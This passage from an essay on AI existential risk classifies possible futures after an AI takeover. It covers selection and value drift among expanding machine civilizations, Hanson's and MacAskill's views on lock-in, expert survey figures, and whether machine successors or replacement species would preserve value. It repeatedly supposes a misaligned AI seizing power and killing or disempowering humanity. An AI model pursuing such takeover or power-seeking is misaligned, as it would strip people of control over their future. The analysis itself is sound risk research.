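Assadi's calculation is about whether humans will choose their future, so it treats a takeover by uncontrolled AI as a separate possibility. But the three conditions also apply to AIs that have already taken over. If none of the conditions holds among those AIs, they may also fail to choose their future.

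### How much a small advantage matters

Competition can magnify tiny differences if growth is exponential. If one branch of the civilization completes 1% more doublings than another in the same time, it will have doubled 1,010 times when the slower branch has doubled 1,000 times. The ten extra doublings increase its size relative to the slower branch by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the faster branch has a slightly different goal, very little of the civilization will still have the original one.

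However, no civilization could grow this much by settling space. A thousand doublings from a single star would require about 10³⁰¹ stars. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion, and settling that many would take only about 37 doublings, after which the faster branch would be about 29% larger than its rival. Ord estimates that our actions could still affect about 20 billion galaxies. If each had 100 billion stars, settling all of them would take about 71 doublings, and the faster branch would be about 63% larger.

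Growth also slows long before the stars run out. A civilization that has filled a region can expand only at its edge, and the edge can't move faster than light. A sphere's volume doubles when its radius grows by about 26%. From a radius of 1,000 light years this takes at least 260 years, but from a radius of a billion light years it takes at least 260 million. The volume then grows at most with the cube of time, so a small advantage doesn't keep compounding.

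A small difference in speed could still matter in a race for the same stars. A branch that travels 1% slower would be 100 million light years behind after 10 billion light years, and would find the best places taken. But branches that had developed the best possible spacecraft might have almost the same top speed. Even in Hanson's model, a second, slower wave could settle places that the first wave passed over because they grow too slowly.

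The number of generations matters as well as the distance. If each colony settles the next star ten light years away, crossing the galaxy takes 10,000 generations, and selection can act in each one. In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range colonization, which needs few generations. If a founder sent its own probes directly to distant galaxies, new strategies would have much less opportunity to evolve on the way.

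Selection might be a greater danger at home than on the frontier. Programs that share a fixed supply of computers can copy and replace one another indefinitely, so 1,000 generations could pass in days without the population growing. A 1% advantage would compound as in the first example. But light crosses a planetary system in hours, so a local ruler could notice the change and stop it, while a ruler of a galaxy could not.

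### Holding territory and expanding first

Once a branch has settled a star, a more aggressive neighbour might not be able to take it. Hunter-gatherers survived on some remote islands long after farmers had taken over the continents, because farmers couldn't reach them. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders as an example. Interstellar distances might protect a settlement similarly, and cosmic isolation would eventually protect whole groups of galaxies completely. If defenders had such an advantage, a slow branch would keep its territory even if it never expanded further.

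It is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence over attack. In Nautilus, Torres uses ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonizing the universe could raise the chance of humanity's annihilation. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this Hobbesian picture, in which powers without a common ruler live in fear of attack, is largely flawed. A civilization of AIs with identical goals would have less to fight over, so we can't learn much about it from either view. A coalition of AIs with different goals would have more reason to worry about conflict.

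Another reply is that an agent with long-term goals could expand first and pursue them later. Assadi traces the idea to Carl Shulman, who applied it in 2012 to spreading happiness to the stars. A civilization that wanted to create happy lives could expand as fast as one that wanted only to expand, then start creating those lives once it was safe from rivals. The two would behave alike while they were competing, so selection couldn't favour one over the other.

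Carrying the goal would slow a probe very little. If the extra instructions reduced its speed by one part in a billion, then after a journey of ten billion light years it would be only ten light years behind a probe without them. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would probably matter more.

This helps some goals more than others. A paperclip maximizer can wait a billion years because it cares about the eventual number of paperclips. The conscious machines in future B might not want to give up friendship and music for that long. If they insisted on a good life now, they could lose much of space to more patient rivals. So selection may do little harm to goals about the distant future but could work against civilizations that care about the present.

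Selection wouldn't preserve the delayed goal either. Whales lost their legs because they no longer used them, and a branch that had no use for its final instructions for a billion years could lose them too without becoming any worse at expanding. The branch would have to depend on backups and error correction to keep them.

### Hanson against MacAskill

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AGI could let one group fix its values for as long as civilization lasts. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that this mixes up two ways values could stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over and forbids change. In the other, nobody chooses the lasting values, and competition in a stable universe continues until the fittest values are the most common.

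Hanson argues that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values, because firms, cities and nations can last almost indefinitely while their values change a great deal. Software doesn't die of old age either, yet its values often change and it tends to decay. He also doubts that one AI will improve so suddenly that it can overpower everyone else. Even if one power did rule the Earth, he expects it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't think "forever" is at issue.

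Immortality alone wouldn't prevent drift. Cities and software both change over time, but cities change partly because residents die and new people arrive, and software usually changes because programmers change it. A ruler with error correction, preserved minds and loyal enforcers, as Finnveden and colleagues describe, would be much better protected against drift. Delaying drift for a billion years would also matter, because a civilization traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in a million years and then run it for the remaining 999 million.

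Hanson's doubts about whether any single power would win are harder to answer, because good storage can't prevent a civilization from starting out divided.

Hanson and MacAskill also disagree about the remedy. MacAskill wants a "long reflection", a long, secure period in which people work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, and he would accept some limits on competition to protect it. Hanson warns in his review that an authority strong enough to impose those limits could itself lock in its values. A machine civilization would face the same choice. The surest way to stop selection is to put one power in charge of everyone, but the civilization's future would then depend on that power's goals.

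### Whether large adaptive systems decay

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson also hypothesizes that complex systems which adapt to particular contexts tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He has reported seeing this in brains, software, product designs, species and individual cells. A company's payroll program, for example, might gain a patch every time the tax law changes. Each patch relies on the earlier ones, until nobody can change the program without breaking something.

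The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offers as a counterexample the open-source software that runs the internet, including the Apache web server. Hanson returns to the subject in *Rot*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, where he asks which systems we care about might switch from growth to decline.

If Hanson is right, perfect backups wouldn't fully protect a machine civilization. A restored older version would lack everything the civilization had learned since, and might not suit its current surroundings. This matters most while the civilization still has to adapt. A paperclip civilization with no technology left to develop and no rivals might face so few new situations that it could run almost unchanged for an extremely long time.

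In a civilization with many independent branches, a younger branch can replace one that has become too rigid to function, as new firms replace old ones. This could save the civilization from collapse, but it makes drift more likely because the replacement may have different goals. Central control could protect the civilization's goals, but it could also leave everyone dependent on a single decaying system.

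### Splitting, drift and collapse

In Future E, a civilization collapses or splits into lineages with different goals. The label for Future E depends on which happens and on what the civilization was like beforehand.

**Splitting without drift** happens if an alliance of AIs with different goals breaks up and each AI keeps its original goal. The future's value may hardly change. If half of the founders wanted paperclips and half wanted staples, the civilization is worthless both before and after the split, so "flawed realization" still fits. If every founder wanted to create good lives, the parts could all succeed without further contact, although a war between them could waste a great deal. Copies with the same goal that merely lose contact aren't a case of future E, because they are still carrying out the original plan.

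**Drift without splitting** happens if the whole civilization changes together, for example because every branch accepts the same faulty update. Nothing has broken apart, so this doesn't strictly fit future E either, but it may affect the label more than a split would. A flourishing civilization that permanently lost its values this way would be a case of subsequent ruination. If a paperclip civilization came to care about conscious beings, the label "permanently worthless" would have been wrong.

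Ord observes that after enough drift, we might be tempted to say that new civilizations had replaced the original one. The case for "continuation" is compatible with this, because the label describes where a civilization came from, whatever its values.

Drift and splitting can also happen together, as in Hanson's model. Splitting then makes it more likely that a good goal survives somewhere. If twenty isolated branches each have an independent 90% chance of losing the goal, there is about an 88% chance that at least one keeps it. But that branch might hold only a twentieth of the galaxies, so most of the value could still be lost.

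**Collapse** happens if the branches can no longer maintain themselves and nobody rebuilds. If no machines survive, the end of *Homo sapiens* becomes final extinction in Torres's sense, at least if successors must last to count. Ord notes that independent settlements across many planets and stars would make a civilization much more robust to disasters, and that after cosmic isolation a disaster in one region could no longer spread to the others. The whole civilization would therefore probably collapse only from a common cause, such as a design flaw in every copy.

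How bad the collapse would be depends on what the machines had been doing. If they had been living good lives, the collapse could prevent most future value. If they had been making paperclips, nothing of value would end, and someone else could still use any stars the machines hadn't reached.

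## What the classification changes in forecasts and priorities

The most quoted forecasts of AI risk don't distinguish between these futures. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the question in the latest survey in the same terms.

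AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for 2023. Researchers disagreed widely in the December 2024 survey, with a 25th percentile of 1% and a 75th percentile of 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Only about a tenth of the invitations produced a response, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies.

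### One number for three futures

Futures A, B and C all count towards the answer, because everyone dies in A and B, and people in C permanently lose all influence. Suppose three researchers each answer 10%, but each has a different future in mind. The table uses assumed values of 100 for a future run by humans, 0 for A, and 70 for B, in line with Pressman's guess about a successor species. The machines in C are assumed to create almost nothing of value.

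| What the researcher expects | Expected deaths | Expected loss of long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of future A | About 800 million | 10 |
| A 10% chance of future B | About 800 million | 3 |
| A 10% chance of future C | None | Almost 10 |

Someone who mainly wants to save lives would find A and B equally alarming, while someone who cares most about the long run would group A with C. The survey's 10% is compatible with all three rows.

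The answers don't show whether respondents think the outcome would be bad, because a successionist could give it a high probability and welcome it. In a discussion of *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a LessWrong post, one commenter tried to reconcile two apparently inconsistent results by supposing that some researchers think severe disempowerment is good, but the commenter had misread which results were at issue.

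How the 10% divides between extinction and disempowerment depends on whether an AI that took power would leave anyone alive. In the comments on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill estimates that if humans lose power, the chance that the species survives past 2100 is more than 50% and perhaps 80% or more. He estimates that today's civilization needs only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so an AI would need only a slight reason to keep some people alive, such as nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise it had made.

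Another commenter finds the arguments for extinction quite compelling. Sparing people might also hold the AI back more at first than MacAskill's figure suggests, because keeping Earth habitable could slow the growth of its factories while they were all there. A slight reason to spare people might then not be enough. And humanity could survive even if billions of people died.

If a researcher who answered 10% agreed with MacAskill's 80%, 8% would be for futures in which some humans survive and 2% for extinction. If the same researcher agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares, nearly all of the 10% would be for extinction. We couldn't learn from either split whether the machines were more like those in A or those in B.

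### What other forecasts count

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, has asked narrower questions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that participants in one of its earlier tournaments put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. In 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

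*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. According to IDM, civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted. The paper's panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030.

| Question | Does A count? | Does B count? | Does C count? |
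|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament: extinction this century | Yes, if by 2100 | Yes, if by 2100 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: at least 10% of people killed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Panel of 272 experts: catastrophe by 2030 | Yes, if by 2030 | Yes, if by 2030 | Probably, as damage to democracy |

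One person could consistently hold both the tournament's 3% and the AI Impacts median of 10% by assigning 7% to futures like C. The AI Impacts question also has no deadline, unlike the tournament's, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without a time span.

Insider.gr also reports that the head of a safety team at Anthropic publicly gave a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. This is a much stronger claim than the similar-sounding AI Impacts median, because it sets a ten-year deadline and counts only futures in which no one survives.

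None of these questions separates A from B. A survey could separate them by asking how likely humans are to lose control, whether any would survive, whether the machines would be conscious, and what the machines would do with the resources they took. Researchers could answer these factual questions without agreeing on how good the outcome would be.

### Who fills the space that humans leave

Classification also affects which dangers seem most important. Many people who care about the very long run treat extinction as a special case because it seems to determine whether there will be any civilization at all. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill argues that this reason doesn't apply to an AI takeover, because an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a growing civilization of its own. Calling the takeover bad in the long run therefore requires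 judging that the AI's civilization would be worse than one that humans controlled.

MacAskill expects most readers to make that judgement. But he sees no strong reason to trust it and yet refuse to judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China. One could reply that any two human futures are far more alike than either is to a future dominated by AI, but MacAskill thinks human futures could still differ dramatically in value.

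Even ordinary extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually develop advanced technology and rebuild civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at about 50%. Taking both figures as exactly 50%, the chance that it stays empty is

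0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

If another civilization would replace us in three quarters of extinction cases, preventing extinction would make the difference between a civilization and none in only the remaining quarter. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilization on average, the long-run value of preventing extinction would be 75% lower than if nobody could replace us.

The reduction depends on the quality of the replacements as well as their probability. If *r* is the chance of a replacement and *q* is its value as a share of ours, preventing extinction keeps 1 − *rq* of its original value. With *r* at 75%, replacements half as good as us would leave 62.5% of that value. Replacements a third better than us would leave none, and anything better would make human extinction an improvement in the long run. (This leaves out the people who would die, and any cost of waiting hundreds of millions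 of years.)

Both probabilities are guesses. We know of only one species that has built a technological civilization, and we have never seen aliens.

A misaligned AI changes the calculation because it might keep out our replacements, by stopping another species from rebuilding on Earth and by settling nearby stars before aliens arrived. The table again uses a value of 100 for a human-run future. It is based on the assumptions that replacements would be as good as us and that an AI would leave no room for them.

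| Event | Expected value afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out, but most other mammals survive | 75 | 25 |
| All life on Earth dies out | 50 | 50 |
| A takeover leads to future B, worth 70 | 70 | 30 |
| A takeover leads to future A, worth nothing | 0 | 100 |

On these figures, A is four times as bad in the long run as a pandemic that kills every human. B is slightly worse than the pandemic, even though its machines live well, because it displaces replacements with an expected value of 75. An AI that never left the solar system or a civilization that collapsed early would leave most of the region to others, so the loss could be much closer to that of ordinary extinction.

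Replacements can even change whether B is an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, which compares an event's loss with the loss from painless extinction. If extinction leaves the universe empty, it loses 100, and B's loss of 30 is well below the threshold of 90, which is 90% of the extinction loss. If others might use the stars instead, so that extinction leaves an expected value of 75, it loses only 25. The threshold then falls to 22.5, and B exceeds it even though its machines are the same in both cases.

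### From survival to quality

MacAskill's argument makes it especially important to say what should survive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which he wrote with Assadi, considers people who think the only lasting effects of our actions are on whether civilization survives. If these people want human-originating civilization to survive, the paper argues, their view gives them no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI takeover wouldn't end that civilization even if it killed every human. If they wanted *Homo sapiens* to survive, alignment could remain a high priority. The paper's label for machine successors is close to "continuation", and using that label here removes a reason to try to prevent a takeover.

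MacAskill doesn't think other effects fade over the long run. In his comments on Hutchinson's post, he gives a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that an event meaningfully changes the long-run value of Earth-originating civilization. He therefore works on AI safety to affect who guides the future.

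Another commenter asked whether the 1% allows for "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, or for other destructive technologies that someone might invent this century. Hutchinson doubts that people can predictably affect the distant future, but now gives somewhat more weight to risks that wouldn't cause extinction.

MacAskill also surveyed people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among nine priorities, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, so the ranking is weak evidence of the field's views.

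### Whether most futures are near-worthless or near-best

MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the claim that nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. They think it is the main support for Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. If Dichotomy is true, a single label matters much less, because almost all that matters is which of the two groups the future falls into.

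One test of Maxipok is an imaginary world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every later period of civilization 5% less valuable. If civilization would otherwise be worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok still favors the government, because the principle is based only on the risk of catastrophe.

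MacAskill and Assadi examine three arguments for Dichotomy:

- **Convergence.** Any reasonably good civilization might move towards the best one. But a permanent dictator, human or machine, could learn what was good and not care.
- **An upper limit on value.** Even a modest utopia might be close to the maximum. But suffering has no obvious lower limit, so some futures could still range from slightly bad to appalling.
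- **Extreme differences in efficiency.** The best uses of matter and energy might be more than a thousand times as valuable as other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this.

If a few billion flourishing people were close to the upper limit, future C might lose very little as long as the machine economy left them a comfortable solar system, unless their powerlessness was itself a great harm.

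The argument from efficiency resembles Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. MacAskill and Assadi warn against inferring that the future will be worthless because most possible uses of matter are worthless. Most arrangements of matter aren't working cars, but General Motors still makes cars. Likewise, developers don't choose AI goals at random, so we can't infer that those goals will be worthless just because most possible goals are.

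MacAskill and Assadi's strongest objection is that different groups may divide up space. If conscious machines that wanted to create good lives held 30% of the stars and paperclip makers held the rest, the future could be about 30% as valuable as if the first group held them all. They add that someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect some futures in the middle. They recognize an exception, since theories on which the best futures are far better could dominate the average, but they argue that averaging this way gives the most influence to ever more extreme theories.

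A defender of Maxipok could make the weaker claim that most permanent departures from the best futures would destroy at least 90% of the value. Those departures would then be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would still be good advice most of the time. Dividing the stars among millions of independent groups might also make the total value more predictable, because good and bad territories would average out. Governments that disagree about what a good future is may still be able to cooperate to avoid disaster.

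A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, raises the more practical objection that nobody knows whether slowing AI down or pressing ahead would reduce the risk. This is at least as much of a problem for subtler attempts to improve the future as it is for Maxipok.

Machine successors make the disagreement matter in practice. Suppose a future without a takeover is worth 100, future A is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance of a takeover that leads to A. The expected value of the future is then 90. One project would halve the chance of a takeover, raising the expected value to 95. Another would leave the chance at 10% but make the resulting civilization like B, which is worth 70, raising the expected value to 97.

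The second project achieves nothing under a species-based definition, because everyone still dies in the takeover. It might eliminate the catastrophe under a definition based on lost value, but only the first project would save lives, about 400 million in expectation.
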